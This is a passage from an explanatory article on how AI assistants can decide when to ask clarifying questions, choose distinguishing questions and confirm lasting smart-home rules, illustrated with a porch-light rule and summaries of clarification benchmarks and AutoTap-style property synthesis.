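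**Some harm can't be undone.** Suppose a rule unlocks the front door, and a wrong firing loses 1,000 instead of 2. Asking is then obviously worth 1.5, but it may not be enough. If the user's answer still leaves a 5% chance that the rule is wrong, each firing loses an average of about 49. Not storing the rule scores zero, which is better. Averages are also a doubtful guide here, since a hundred convenient unlockings don't make up for one burglary. The useful choice may be between refusing such a rule and finding a safer version, and a question only helps to make that choice.

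### Asking now for a preference needed later

The calculation assumes that the assistant can identify what it's uncertain about. It can detect that the request doesn't specify whether the rule is for tonight or every night. But nothing in the request suggests that the daughter works late shifts, and the best time to learn about them may be weeks earlier, during a conversation about something else.

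*Ask Now, Use Later* (Wu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) tests whether software agents ask for this kind of information. Its test, ATRBench ("ask to remember"), gives each of 20 invented users a set of lasting preferences that the user never volunteers. One user, for example, avoids crowded or loud events. An agent that never finds this out later accepts an invitation to one while the user is offline.

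Each test had two phases:

1. The agent helped the user with an average of 28 everyday tasks, such as bookings and shopping. A language model played the user. The agent could ask about lasting preferences at any time, and if a question matched a hidden one, the user gave the true answer.
2. The user went offline. The agent then faced new tasks, each of which depended on one hidden preference, with only the record of the earlier conversations to go on. Only its first relevant decision counted, since no one was there to correct it.

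The researchers ran eight models in four ways. The table gives the share of later tasks that five of them got right.

| Model | No advice about asking | Told that asking could help | Told to ask in every session | Given the preference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.0% | 13.3% | 24.9% | 88.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22.2% | 28.7% | 32.1% | 92.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 20.1% | 32.0% | 26.5% | 96.7% |
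| MiniMax M2.7 | 20.4% | 21.3% | 18.2% | 82.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 23.7% | 23.2% | 26.5% | 93.0% |

Giving all eight the preference raised their accuracy by 62.1 to 76.6 percentage points. Advising or ordering them to ask recovered at most 15.5% of that gap.

The agents mostly failed to discover the hidden preferences, but they applied the ones they discovered fairly well. When told that asking could help, four models asked a meaningful number of questions and correctly applied between 78% and 100% of what they learned. But most models hardly asked at all, even with that advice. GPT-5.4 asked roughly one question per hundred sessions. When the researchers required a question in every session, seven of the eight models complied, but only 6% to 10% of their questions matched a hidden preference.

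If 8% of questions hit and each question carries a penalty of 1.5, as in the illustration above, each hit has to save almost 19 to break even. If preventing one wrong firing saves 3, a hit has to prevent just over six of them. That's plausible for a nightly rule, but a family would have to put up with about a dozen questions for each useful answer.

The size of the gap partly reflects how Wu and colleagues built the test. They kept only preferences that went against what a helpful agent would normally do, and only tasks that an agent usually failed without knowing the preference. The scores of 15% to 24% therefore don't show how often agents get everyday tasks wrong. For 28% of the preferences, none of the chosen everyday tasks involved the same kind of action, so the agent had little reason to ask about them. Sensible questions could also count as misses if the invented user had no matching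 preference.

Real users would also differ because they sometimes volunteer what they want and their preferences change, whereas the preferences in ATRBench are fixed. The researchers warn that an agent trained to collect preferences could ask intrusive questions or keep answers longer than people expect. A household might welcome "Does anyone come home after eleven?" from an assistant setting up a porch-light rule but find the same question unsettling when someone is ordering groceries.

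### What developers tell their models to do

OpenAI's *Model Spec* describes how the company intends its models to behave. The October 2025 version told models to work out which actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants, and to ask clarifying questions "as appropriate". It gave the example of a user who says "clean up my desktop" and loses all their files because the model misunderstood. It also called for extra care with actions that are hard to reverse, such as sending an email.

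However, OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says that agents should fill in missing details themselves rather than stop at every gap, while carefully controlling side effects. Neither piece of advice fully fits a porch-light rule, because its gaps are small but its effects can last for months.

OpenAI has since revised the document more than once, and the version of 29 October 2026 has a section on memory and context that comes closer to the problem of lasting rules. According to *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (Cornelißen, 2026), the model shouldn't turn a request made in one situation into a lasting preference unless the user says so. If something is unclear or sensitive, or an action would be costly, it should state its assumption or ask. The section covers what a model remembers, not home automation, but the same principle would favour "tonight only" for the porch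 light.

A model can judge the harm from a mistaken rule by one firing or by all of them together. Turning off a porch light at the wrong time once is a minor nuisance, so a model that considers only one firing has no reason to ask the user about it, but it might ask if it considered the same mistake repeated all winter.

Cornelißen also describes an example from the Spec in which an agent pays bills automatically but asks before paying one whose bank details have changed. Asking only when something unusual happens works for bills because a payment can usually wait for an answer. But if the daughter is still out at eleven at night, her father may be asleep, so the assistant would need a safe default, such as leaving the light on until she is home.

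The new Spec also covers clear requests that the user may regret. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage that allows the model to raise overlooked consequences, but not to act as if the user had already made the decision it predicts they would eventually make. An assistant that suspects a rule needs an exception for late arrivals could therefore mention it, but shouldn't quietly add "if everyone is home" to the rule.

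Mowshowitz criticises many of the new examples because their answers are too obvious to help with hard cases. The bank details example seems to be one of these, since an unexpected change is a well-known sign of fraud. He also points out that OpenAI has moved the principle on controlling side effects to a level where users can explicitly override it. The Spec is a statement of aims, and Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models don't yet fully follow it.

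Anthropic's equivalent for its Claude models is *Claude's Constitution* (2026). Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with the Spec's principles and rules of action. A character-based approach probably relies more on the model's judgment about when to confirm. That could help with requests that no list of examples covers, but households may find it harder to predict which rules the assistant will ask about.

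## Which question to ask: choosing between candidate programs

When a question is worth the interruption, the assistant has to decide which one to ask. In 2019 Palekar and colleagues suggested describing a situation and asking the user what should happen in it, but they did not explain how software could find a useful situation among so many. Researchers in program synthesis, the automatic construction of programs from descriptions or examples, have a method for this. The software generates several programs that fit the request, finds a situation in which they behave differently, and asks the user what should happen then.

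### Four candidate rules for the porch light

Suppose the assistant has come up with four candidate rules for "turn the porch light off at eleven". The table shows what each would do on three evenings, assuming another routine turns the light on at sunset every day.

| Candidate rule | Tonight, everyone home | Tonight, someone out until 11:30 | Tomorrow, everyone home |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Nightly:** off at eleven every night | Off at 11:00 | Off at 11:00 | Off at 11:00 |
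| **Everyone-home:** off at eleven every night, but only if everyone is home then | Off at 11:00 | On all night | Off at 11:00 |
| **Last-person:** off every night at eleven or when the last person returns, whichever is later | Off at 11:00 | Off at 11:30 | Off at 11:00 |
| **Tonight-only:** off at eleven tonight | Off at 11:00 | Off at 11:00 | On all night |

An answer about one of these evenings eliminates the rules that would have done something else. If the four rules are equally likely, the value of a yes-or-no question depends on how evenly it splits them. The usual unit is the bit, and one bit is enough to choose between two equally likely options. If *p* is the share of rules that match a "yes", then:

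information = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*)

The question "If someone is still out at eleven tonight, should the light go off anyway?" splits the four rules two and two, which gives 1 bit of information. "Should it go off at eleven tomorrow, if everyone is home?" splits them three and one, which gives about 0.81 bits. A question about tonight with everyone home gives no information, because all four rules do the same thing. The speaker probably has that evening in mind, so if an assistant checks only the obvious case, a "yes" won't help it choose between the rules.

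Choosing among four equally likely rules takes 2 bits, so two well-chosen yes-or-no questions are enough. The assistant can first ask whether the light should go off even if someone is out. If yes, only the nightly and tonight-only rules remain, and a question about tomorrow separates them. If no, the assistant can ask whether the light should go off once that person gets home. Starting with the question about tomorrow would take 2.25 questions on average, and sometimes three.

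The best first question depends on how likely each rule is and on the household's other rules. If the tonight-only rule has a 50% chance and the other three share the rest equally, the question about tomorrow gives 1 bit and the one about someone being out gives 0.92. Without the sunset routine, the light would stay off tomorrow under all four rules unless somebody switched it on, so asking about tomorrow wouldn't distinguish them.

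The method can choose only from the rules on the list. Suppose a father wants the light left on tonight until his daughter gets home, and hasn't thought about other nights. He would correctly answer that the light should stay on at eleven and go off when she returns. The assistant would then store the last-person rule for every night, because its only one-night rule has no exception for late arrivals.

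### Distinguishing inputs

In program synthesis, a distinguishing input is one on which two candidate programs give different results. *Satisfiability and Synthesis Modulo Oracles* (2021) describes software that searches for one by taking a candidate and looking for another program that matches it on every input tried so far but differs on a new one. The software then requests the correct result on the new input. According to *A Theory of Formal Synthesis via Inductive Learning* (2015), this quickly rules out wrong programs, so the computationally intensive check of whether a program is fully correct can wait until only one is left.

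An early example is *Oracle-Guided Component-Based Program Synthesis* (Jha, Gulwani and colleagues, 2010), which built short programs for manipulating the bits of a number and for working out what disguised code does. Later tools asked ordinary users the questions. FlashProg, which extracts data from text files, asked about differences between its two top-ranked programs. In a doctoral thesis, Mayer reports that people made fewer errors and felt more confident with FlashProg's questions and its display of ambiguities. *Interactive Program Synthesis* (2017) added that a question can cover just part of a result. For example, a system could ask whether the porch light should be on at five past eleven, rather than asking about the whole night.

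Language models then made it easy to generate candidate programs from an ordinary sentence. TiCoder (Fakhoury et al., 2024) shows the user tests of what the program should do and ranks the candidates by the user's verdicts. ClarifyGPT (Mu et al., 2024) has a model write several programs for the same request, runs them, and asks the user about any differences in their output.

### Multiple-choice questions about behaviour

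Asking for the correct result on a particular input works badly when the result is complicated. Barnaby, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Choose, Don't Label*, give the example of a woman who wants to blur every face in her photos except her own. One edited photo could also fit a program that blurs everyone who isn't smiling. An older system might ask her to mark up a crowded group photo, which is slow and easy to get wrong. Their tool, Socrates, describes an imaginary photo of three people and lets her choose which faces should stay clear. It works in five steps:

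1. For each pair of candidate programs, Socrates works out the conditions under which their results differ.
2. It combines these conditions into one situation that separates as many pairs as possible, with a penalty for each extra detail.
3. It works out what each program would do in that situation, and sorts the programs into at most four groups of roughly equal size.
4. It finds a short description of each group's behaviour that excludes the other groups. A language model puts the situation and the descriptions into plain English.
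5. It removes the programs that conflict with the user's answer, and repeats the process until all the remaining programs behave the same.

For the porch light, an evening when someone is out until 11:30 separates five of the six pairs of rules, while tomorrow, with everyone home, separates only three. Socrates would therefore choose the first evening and might ask: "Someone is out until half past eleven tonight. Should the light go off at eleven, go off when they get home, or stay on all night?" The answer gives 1.5 bits instead of 1. Only "off at eleven" leaves two rules to choose between, so the assistant needs an average of 1.5 questions instead of two.

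Barnaby and colleagues tested Socrates on 157 tasks involving tables, structured data files, image editing and image search. Each task started with dozens to more than a thousand candidates. Socrates found the right program every time, after four to six questions on average. Three older methods succeeded on 76% to 86% of the tasks they attempted. Their failures came mostly from comparing programs on a fixed set of inputs and stopping once the remaining programs agreed on those. A porch-light assistant would make the same mistake if it compared candidate rules only on evenings when everyone was home.

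Socrates asked about twice as many questions when the researchers let it use any situation that separated two programs.

The perfect score assumes that the right program is among the candidates and that every answer is correct. In a separate study, 18 computer science students answered 88.5% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, compared with 64.1% when they had to supply the result for a particular input. Even with multiple-choice questions, one wrong answer causes Socrates to permanently remove the intended program. If each answer has an independent 88.5% chance of being right, a user will answer two questions correctly 78% of the time, and four questions only 61% of the time.

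The students could also read the options, whereas someone talking to an assistant would have to remember them after hearing them once.

### When every program agrees

ClarifyGPT asks a question only if the programs it generates behave differently. This assumes that a model given an unclear request will write different programs. Richter and Papadakis found that it often doesn't (*Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, 2026). A model can settle on one interpretation and write essentially the same program each time, which they call semantic collapse. The collapse is harmful when that interpretation is wrong, because nothing in the programs reveals the problem.

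In one of their examples, the task is to find the largest value in a list that mixes numbers with text. Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently returned the largest number of any kind, but the tests required the largest whole number.

The researchers had three models each write ten programs for each of several hundred short Python problems, including versions that other researchers had deliberately made ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory. For 50% to 73% of the flawed versions, all ten programs behaved the same. The programs agreed on a wrong answer for 23% to 55% of the flawed versions, compared with roughly 10% to 16% of the originals. On a harder set of competition problems, making the descriptions unclear hardly changed this rate, so the shared mistakes there probably came mainly from the problems' difficulty.

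Ten matching programs are also fairly weak statistical evidence. A model that writes a different program one time in four would still produce ten alike about 6% of the time. Richter and Papadakis calculate that it would take about 300 matching programs to be 95% confident that the chance of seeing another interpretation is below 1%. Even then, the result would show only which program the model tends to write, and a speaker whose request produced the nightly porch-light rule all 300 times may still have meant only tonight.

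Richter and Papadakis then simulated clarifying conversations with ClarifyGPT's method. GPT-4.1-mini wrote the programs, and another model that knew the correct behaviour played the user. In 11% to 49.7% of tasks, depending on the problem set, the system asked no questions and produced a wrong program.

Asking questions raised the share of correct programs on the ambiguous Python problems from 36.4% to 51.3%, but the same model got 75.8% right when the descriptions were clear. One reason for the gap is that the method could ask only about differences among the programs the model had written. If a model writes several nightly rules that differ only in whether the light dims first, the assistant can ask only about dimming.

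Disagreement between candidate programs is a useful but imperfect sign that a request is ambiguous. In *Clarity Is Not Assumed* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), two programs that GPT-4 wrote for the same request behaved differently 28% of the time when the request was ambiguous and 14% when it was clear. Programs can disagree about a clear request because one has a bug, for example, so software that treats every disagreement as an ambiguity will ask some pointless questions.

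### Testing whether the answer matters

A newer method, *CONTRA* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026), starts with possible questions and then writes programs to find out whether the answers matter:

1. A language model lists questions about the request, with two plausible answers to each. It usually stops after two rounds in a row add nothing new.
2. The model drops questions that have nothing to do with the program's behaviour, and questions that the request already answers. Before dropping a question as already answered, it must cite the words that settle it.
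3. For each remaining question, the model writes three programs that assume one answer and three that assume the other. CONTRA runs all six on at least seven shared inputs. It counts a result only if at least two of the three programs in a group agree, and keeps the question only if the two groups differ on at least one input.
4. The model asks one of the surviving questions, then uses the answer to decide whether to ask another, up to a limit of five.

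CONTRA writes a program for each answer to a question, so it could ask "Tonight, or every night?" even if the model would otherwise always write a nightly rule. But the model still has to generate that question. The third step would remove a question like "Should the light fade out or switch off?" if the lamp can't dim.

That step can also remove a question the user needs. If everyone happens to be home by ten on all seven test evenings, the six porch-light rules will behave the same and CONTRA will discard the question about late arrivals. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that failing to find a difference doesn't prove the answers are equivalent. With GPT-5-mini, switching the check off increased the share of necessary questions that CONTRA asked from 34.6% to 38.9%. But CONTRA also asked more unnecessary questions, and the share of its questions that were useful fell from 36.2% to 28.0%.

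### How often models ask when they should

Those percentages come from *ClarifyCodeBench* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a test from the same university. Two doctoral students took 419 programming problems, deleted one to three necessary details from each, and wrote down the question that would recover each missing detail. A model can ask questions or write the program straight away, and it gets credit only for questions that match the missing details.

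The problems required 1.65 questions on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked 0.29, and slightly fewer when it reasoned first, while GPT-5 asked 0.70. Gemini 2.5 Flash asked 2.22, but many of its questions weren't about the missing details. When a problem had one missing detail, the best model asked about it 30% of the time. When two were missing, no model asked about both more than 8% of the time. An assistant that asks whether a porch-light rule repeats, but not whether it has exceptions, could still store the wrong rule.

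The CONTRA experiments tested newer models on the same 419 problems, plus 80 clear ones. The table shows how the models did with a simple instruction to ask or write code, and with CONTRA.

| Model | Necessary questions asked: alone | Necessary questions asked: with CONTRA | Questions that were useful: alone | Questions that were useful: with CONTRA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 15.1% | 36.7% | 59.3% | 50.2% |
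| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 31.8% | 44.3% | 44.7% | 58.7% |
| Grok 4.5 | 16.0% | 36.5% | 41.8% | 36.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 14.3% | 34.6% | 20.6% | 36.2% |

GPT-5.5 asked sensible questions, but it missed about 85% of the ones it needed to ask. CONTRA more than doubled the share of necessary questions asked, while adding a few more unnecessary ones. ClarifyGPT's method asked 28.3% of the necessary questions on average across the four models, but only 16.6% of its questions were useful. Newer versions of these models may ask more often.

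Better questions led to only slightly better programs. With CONTRA, the share of correct programs rose from 62.5% to 64.6% for GPT-5.5 and from 56.1% to 57.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models may have filled in many of the missing details correctly without the questions, since the problems came from public programming contests and the rest of each description was intact. A household assistant can't rely on this, because no public source contains a family's preferences.

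Asking a model whether a request is unclear doesn't seem to solve the problem either. In the tests by Yang and colleagues, Claude 3.5 flagged at least 97% of requests that contained an ambiguous word, but about half of the requests it flagged were clear. Flagging every request would have worked about as well. Newer models may be more discriminating, but an assistant shouldn't treat a flag as evidence of ambiguity without checking how often the model also flags clear requests.

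### Very short requests and vague answers

The porch-light request is much shorter than a programming problem. *Don't Guess, Just Ask* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tests requests closer to that length, although for far more complicated software. Each of the 341 requests is for a game, a small app or a website and is about a dozen words long, but the full specifications average 193 separate requirements. The researchers told six models to clarify the request before writing a specification, so the experiment measures how well models ask questions, not whether they choose to ask them.

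GPT-5.6-Sol played users who gave precise answers, users who were vague and users who changed their minds, all based on records of real conversations with coding software. On average, 45% of the models' questions to precise users clarified at least one requirement, compared with 21% for users who changed their minds and 18% for vague users.

GPT-5.6-Sol, which was also one of the six models tested, usually stopped after two or three questions with a precise user. With a vague user it asked 14 or 15, but only 8% of them clarified anything. A casual speaker might well be similarly vague and answer "Tonight, or every night?" with "whatever's easiest". The assistant would then probably do better to suggest a specific rule than to ask a dozen more questions.

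The models that asked the most useful questions didn't write the best specifications. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest share of useful questions, 33%, but its specifications scored only 0.36 for matching the full requirements, on a scale from −1 to 1. GPT-5.6-Sol had the lowest share, 20%, and scored 0.73. It may have had an advantage because the same model played the user, but it also wrote the best specifications without asking anything.

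Clarification improved the finished software much more here than in the CONTRA experiments. On the small apps, the score was 0.45 when the model worked directly from the short request, 0.54 when it first wrote a specification by itself, and 0.94 when it asked questions before writing one. This may be because the original requests left out almost everything, whereas the contest problems lacked only a few details. The porch-light request falls between the two, since it is very short but has only a few gaps that matter.

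### Applying the method at home

None of these papers tested household rules. Finding a distinguishing situation should be easier for a porch light than for a photo-editing program, because fewer things affect the rule. If four people live in the house and each is either home or out, there are 16 combinations at eleven o'clock, or 32 if tonight and later nights are counted separately. Software can run every candidate rule through all 32 almost instantly.

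The assistant needs to simulate more than the moment at eleven, because the everyone-home and last-person rules both leave the light on then and differ only when somebody gets back later. The situation therefore has to be a sequence of events. The 2015 experiments also suggest that the assistant should ask what the light should do at a particular time, because people often confuse "when everyone is home" with "when the last person gets home".

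If the home keeps a record of who was in, the assistant could ask about real evenings. Suppose the daughter came home late on four of the past 30 nights, including last Thursday. The nightly and everyone-home rules would have behaved differently on those four nights, so the assistant could ask whether the light should have stayed on last Thursday. People may find a remembered evening easier to judge than an imaginary one, though some households would rather not keep such a record.

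The assistant needs to include a candidate rule with an exception for late arrivals, which general knowledge about households could suggest even if it doesn't know about the daughter in advance. If every candidate ignores who is home, they will all behave the same on the nights when she is out, and searching through situations won't reveal the missing exception.

Speed could be a problem in a spoken conversation. Socrates took three to eight seconds to prepare each question. CONTRA, demonstrated as an add-on for a coding tool, took 90 seconds to report which choices the software had made and another 15 to test one of them. But a rule that someone requests at dinner won't run until eleven, so the assistant has a few hours to compare the candidates and ask one good question.

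Bits measure only uncertainty, so a question that splits the candidates less evenly can be the better choice if it prevents a worse mistake. Asking whether the light should fade or switch off might split the candidates perfectly, but a wrong guess would hardly matter. A question about late arrivals might be more useful despite a less even split, because a wrong guess would leave someone on a dark porch.

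Most of these tests also had one user and one correct answer for each request. In a household, the father may want the light off at eleven while the daughter wants it on until she gets home. Whoever is talking to the assistant would settle the rule for both of them.

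## Confirming a rule: reading it back, or stating what must never happen

Before storing a rule, the assistant can check it with the speaker by reading it back. Or it can ask the speaker for a property, which is a statement such as "nobody should come home to a dark porch" that must always hold, whichever rules are running. Software then tests the rule against that property.

The system should generate its read-back from the finished rule. But in the reminder studies by Chan and colleagues, people confirmed a sentence before the software had written the function.

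### Reading back what the software wrote

Liu, Sarkar and colleagues (2023), in *What It Wants Me To Say*, built a read-back of this kind for spreadsheets. The user types a request in Excel, and OpenAI's Codex model writes and runs a short program that the user never sees. Separate software that doesn't use a language model then translates the program into numbered steps in fairly plain English. The user can edit the steps and submit them as a new request.

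In their example, a table lists astronauts, their hours in space and their missions. The request "calculate average mission length" produces a column with gaps in it. The steps show that the program divided the hours by the number of times "STS" appeared in the list of missions, which left gaps for astronauts who had flown only on missions with other names. The user changes that step to count the commas and add one. If the software had replied only that it had calculated the average mission length, the user would have seen the gaps without knowing what caused them.

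The steps also have to work as instructions, so Liu and colleagues fed them back into Codex to see whether it produced the same output. It did about 85% of the time, both for 126 test requests and for 191 requests from people in their study. So roughly one read-back in seven would have produced something different even if repeated word for word. A father who repeats the assistant's sentence with "half past eleven" in place of "eleven" could change more than the time. An assistant can avoid this by changing only the time in the stored rule.

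In the study, 12 people used this version and 12 used one that gave general advice, such as breaking the task into steps and naming the kind of result they expected. Everyone completed all three tasks. People with the read-back took longer on average (about 33 minutes versus 28) and needed more attempts on each task, but neither difference was statistically significant. Ratings for workload and usability didn't differ significantly either. The study gives no reason to think the read-back saved time, though with groups this small it could have missed a moderate effect in either direction.

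The read-back did change how people recovered from mistakes. One task asked how many Super Bowls New Orleans had won, and the software sometimes counted the ones the city had hosted. A participant with the read-back saw "Host City" in the steps and redirected the software to the column of winners. People with the read-back also recognised and built on partly correct answers more often, 19 times compared with 7 in the other group. They said the steps made them trust the results more.

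Liu and colleagues suggest that voice assistants could use the same technique, but it is harder to apply to a porch light. The spreadsheet user saw gaps in the column and knew to look for a mistake, whereas the porch-light rule produces no visible result until eleven. The steps also stayed on the screen, and few people could follow a step like "column Space Flight (hr) divided by count 'STS' from column Missions" by ear. Of the 24 participants, 14 also had at least moderate programming experience.

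### What a spoken read-back should contain

An assistant that answers "OK, porch light off at eleven" has only echoed the request. That sentence fits all twelve candidate rules. Each addition gives the speaker something else to object to:

| Read-back | What the speaker can now catch |
| --- | --- |
| "Porch light off at eleven" | The wrong hour or the wrong light |
| "… every night" | A rule that repeats when they meant tonight |
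| "… even if someone is still out" | The missing exception for late arrivals |
| "… until you cancel it" | The missing end date |

None of the experiments here compared a short read-back with a long one, so the case for the longer version is mostly logical. *Towards Usable Security Analysis Tools for Trigger-Action Programming* (McCall, Zeng and colleagues, 2023), a survey of 447 smart-home users, offers some indirect evidence that the exception should be specific. In one part, 273 of the users saw sets of rules with one missing and tried to write it. The researchers told some of them only that a rule was missing. Others also learned the state of the home in which it was needed, or got a full account of the events leading up to that state.

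| Information given | Correct rule, window task | Correct rule, temperature task |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A rule is missing | 19% | 62% |
| A rule is missing, and the state in which the home needs it | 50% | 73% |
| A full account of the events | 20% | 57% |

"With no exceptions" resembles the first row, since the speaker learns that something might be missing but not where to look. "Even if someone is still out" resembles the second row. The third row suggests that a longer explanation can remove the advantage. These people wrote rules on a screen, so the comparison with a spoken read-back is loose.

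The order of information in the confirmation may matter too. One interviewee in *Language and Mental Models in Trigger-Action Programming* (Andrao, 2025) remarked that listeners lose interest towards the end of a sentence. That is one person's opinion, but it seems a sensible reason to start with the part the user didn't supply: "Even if someone's out, the porch light will go off at eleven every night until you cancel it."

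### Words for events and states

A read-back can also fail because the speaker takes the trigger to be an event when the assistant means a state. Andrao tested this with 85 Italian speakers with no programming training. Each read a short scenario and a rule such as "as soon as it rains, close the window immediately", then decided whether the trigger was momentary or lasting. Guessing would be right half the time. The table gives the results for the 81 people in the analysis.

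| Word introducing the trigger | Events identified correctly | States identified correctly |
| --- | --- | --- |
| As soon as | 93.8% | Not tested |
| If | 64.0% | 50.0% |
| When | 42.8% | Not tested |
| While | Not tested | 95.1% |
| As long as | Not tested | 92.8% |

People interpreted "when" correctly less often than they would have by guessing. They more often took "when it rains" to mean the whole time it is raining than the moment the rain starts. Several research tools, including the one by Desolda and colleagues, use "when" to introduce events.

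Asked to choose the better instruction for an event, however, people picked "when it rains" over "if it rains" 63% of the time, and "when it starts to rain" over "if it starts to rain" 75% of the time. They also preferred "when it rains" to "as soon as it rains", but preferred "as soon as it starts to rain" to "when it starts to rain". A designer who asked people which wording sounded most natural could easily choose the one they misread.

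The words were Italian and the participants were between 20 and 34, so an English read-back would need its own test. The English phrase "as long as" is a particular problem because it can also mean "provided that". "The light goes off at eleven as long as everyone is home" sounds like a condition the software checks once, but "the light stays off as long as everyone is home" describes the whole night.

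The phrase "as long as" might still help with missing reversals. In the interviews, it led some people to mention what should happen afterwards. One said that they could open the door again once they had finished studying. A read-back such as "the heating stays at 72 as long as it's below 40 outside" might similarly remind the speaker that the heating has to go off again, provided the assistant has stored a rule that turns it off.

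For the porch light, "at eleven" is clear enough as an event, but what should happen afterward is unclear. A plain second sentence explains that better than any conjunction: "If someone turns it on after that, it stays on."

### Stating a property: how AutoTap works

The speaker can say what a rule should guarantee instead of checking it sentence by sentence. In *AutoTap*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2019) built a system that turns such statements into rules. Their main example is someone who wants the window closed whenever it is raining. The obvious rule, "if it begins to rain, close the window", doesn't guarantee this, because a person or another rule could open the window during the rain.

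AutoTap's users fill in a template from menus: "[window closed] should [always] be active while [raining]". The system translates the result into linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about what happens over time:

G(raining → window closed)

"G" means "at every moment", and the arrow means "if … then". The formula holds for a series of home states s₀, s₁, s₂, … if, in each state, either it isn't raining or the window is closed. The home satisfies the property only if the formula holds for every series that could occur.

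AutoTap then builds the rules:

1. It lists the states that the devices can be in, and the events that lead from one to another. Rain and one window give four states.
2. It finds every event that leads from a permitted state to a forbidden one. Only "raining with the window open" is forbidden here, and two events lead to it: the rain can begin while the window is open, or the window can open while it is raining.
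3. For each of these events, it writes a rule that reacts to the event and leaves the forbidden state at once. Software can't stop the rain, so both rules close the window.

The resulting rules are "if it begins to rain while the window is open, close the window" and "if the window opens while it is raining, close the window". The window can still open in dry weather, because AutoTap interferes only with changes that lead to a forbidden state. AutoTap also allows the window to be open briefly in the rain before a rule closes it.

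### Repairing the porch-light rule

AutoTap can also repair rules that already exist. Suppose a household has a routine that turns the porch light on at sunset and a rule that turns it off at eleven, and the father adds a property:

G(dark and someone is out → porch light on)

If "dark" begins at sunset, four events could break this property. Following AutoTap's method gives these repairs:

| Event | Repair |
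| --- | --- |
| The eleven o'clock rule turns the light off while someone is out | Run that rule only if everyone is home |
| Somebody switches the light off by hand while someone is out | Turn it back on |
| Somebody goes out after dark while the light is off | Turn it on |
| Night falls while someone is out and the light is off | None needed, because the sunset routine turns it on |

For the first event, AutoTap narrows the existing rule. Otherwise one rule would turn the light off and another would immediately turn it back on.

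When the daughter gets home at half past eleven, the porch is now lit. But the light then stays on all night, since the property covers only the times when someone is out. The father needs a second one:

G(between eleven and sunrise, and everyone is home → porch light off)

With both properties, the light follows the last-person rule from the earlier list of candidates, and the father did not have to work out any triggers.

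The second property allows no exceptions, so if the father switches the light on at midnight to look for the cat, it will go straight off again, which he probably didn't want. A set of repairs therefore needs its own read-back. *SHACR* (2026), a framework for resolving conflicts between home automations, shows the user each proposed change, the rules it affects and the expected outcome, and waits for explicit approval. The expected outcome would probably help the father more than the rules would, if it included the fact that nobody will be able to keep the light on at midnight.

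Properties can also reveal disagreements. If the father never wants the light on after eleven, and the daughter always wants it on while she is out in the dark, no set of rules can satisfy both. With ordinary rules, the household might not discover the conflict until she got home. AutoTap reports such conflicts and leaves people to settle them.

### How well people state properties

To design the templates, Zhang and colleagues asked 71 owners of smart devices to write ten things that should always or never be true in their homes. Seven sentence patterns covered nearly all the answers. Half the participants first saw four examples, and 62% of their statements depended on some circumstance, as in "The stove should always be off if no one is home." Only about a third of the statements from the other participants did. The remaining statements in both groups were mostly unconditional, such as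 "Smart refrigerator should always be on." An assistant that asks "What should never happen?" without giving examples may therefore get a blanket rule, which is the kind most likely to need exceptions.

In a second study, 78 people each did 7 of 14 tasks, expressing everyday goals either as rules or as properties. On every task, more people succeeded with properties than with rules, and the difference was statistically significant for five tasks. The advantage was greatest where one property replaced several rules. In one task, a robot vacuum cleaner kept getting stuck on the drawstring of an open curtain. Fewer than 5% of the people writing rules covered both the robot starting while the curtain is open and the curtain opening while the robot is running. Over 55% of those writing properties solved the task.

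The tasks probably favoured writing properties, because they came partly from the first study, in which people wrote properties. People also gave properties a slightly lower usability score (63.2 against 70.4, *p* = 0.052).

AutoTap itself was reliable when it had the right properties. It produced working rules for 157 of the 158 correct sets of properties participants wrote. It failed on the one that required an oven door to close and lock when a particular person entered the kitchen, because it could respond to an event with only one action. AutoTap also repaired 23 of 25 rule sets that the researchers had deliberately broken. In the two failures, a rule meant to keep a thermostat from going above 80 degrees set it to 81, which triggered the same rule again.

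So most of the risk lies in the property. McCall and colleagues examined this in another part of their survey by asking 174 people to fill in templates from AutoTap and a similar tool. The table shows the share who did so correctly. A dash marks a combination the researchers didn't test.

| Template | Windows closed in the rain | Room below 73°F at night | Dryer off until 5 pm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
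| I [always/never] want … | 98% | – | – |
| … should [always/never] be active | 91% | 62% | – |
| … should [always/never] be active while … | 67% | 39% | 75% |
| … and … should [always/never] occur together | 37% | 7% | – |
| … should [only/never] happen when … | – | – | 63% |
| Whenever … make sure that … | – | 0% | 57% |
| … should [always/never] happen within … after … | – | – | 12% |

The same person could plausibly succeed with one wording and fail with another. Everyone who used "always occur together" for the window got it wrong. They seem to have read it as "if it rains, the window is closed", but in the tool it applies in both directions, so the window would also have to be open whenever it was dry. Some people in the AutoTap study made the same mistake with the vacuum cleaner, so their version would have started it every time the curtain opened.

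The "whenever" template shows the same mismatch as "when" did in Italian. People most often chose it as the most natural wording in two of the situations, yet nobody filled it in correctly for the room temperature. McCall and colleagues suggest that designers might do better to avoid it. Experience with home automation made little consistent difference to these results.

A spoken assistant could choose the wording itself so that people don't need the templates, but it would then have to check its translation. *VeriPlan* (Lee, Porfirio and colleagues, 2025) combined properties with a read-back. A language model wrote a plan, and the system extracted the user's requirements, turned them into temporal logic and translated them back into ordinary language for the user to correct. A model checker, software that tests every possible sequence of events, then compared the plan with the requirements.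 Users could also set how strict each requirement was. A father could use such a setting to make "lit while someone is out" firm and "dark after eleven" flexible, so the light would stay on while he looked for the cat. In a study with 12 people, the approach improved their ratings of the plans and their satisfaction with the system. The study used plans rather than household rules, so it didn't test the effects of living with a forgotten requirement for months.

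### Properties that nobody mentions

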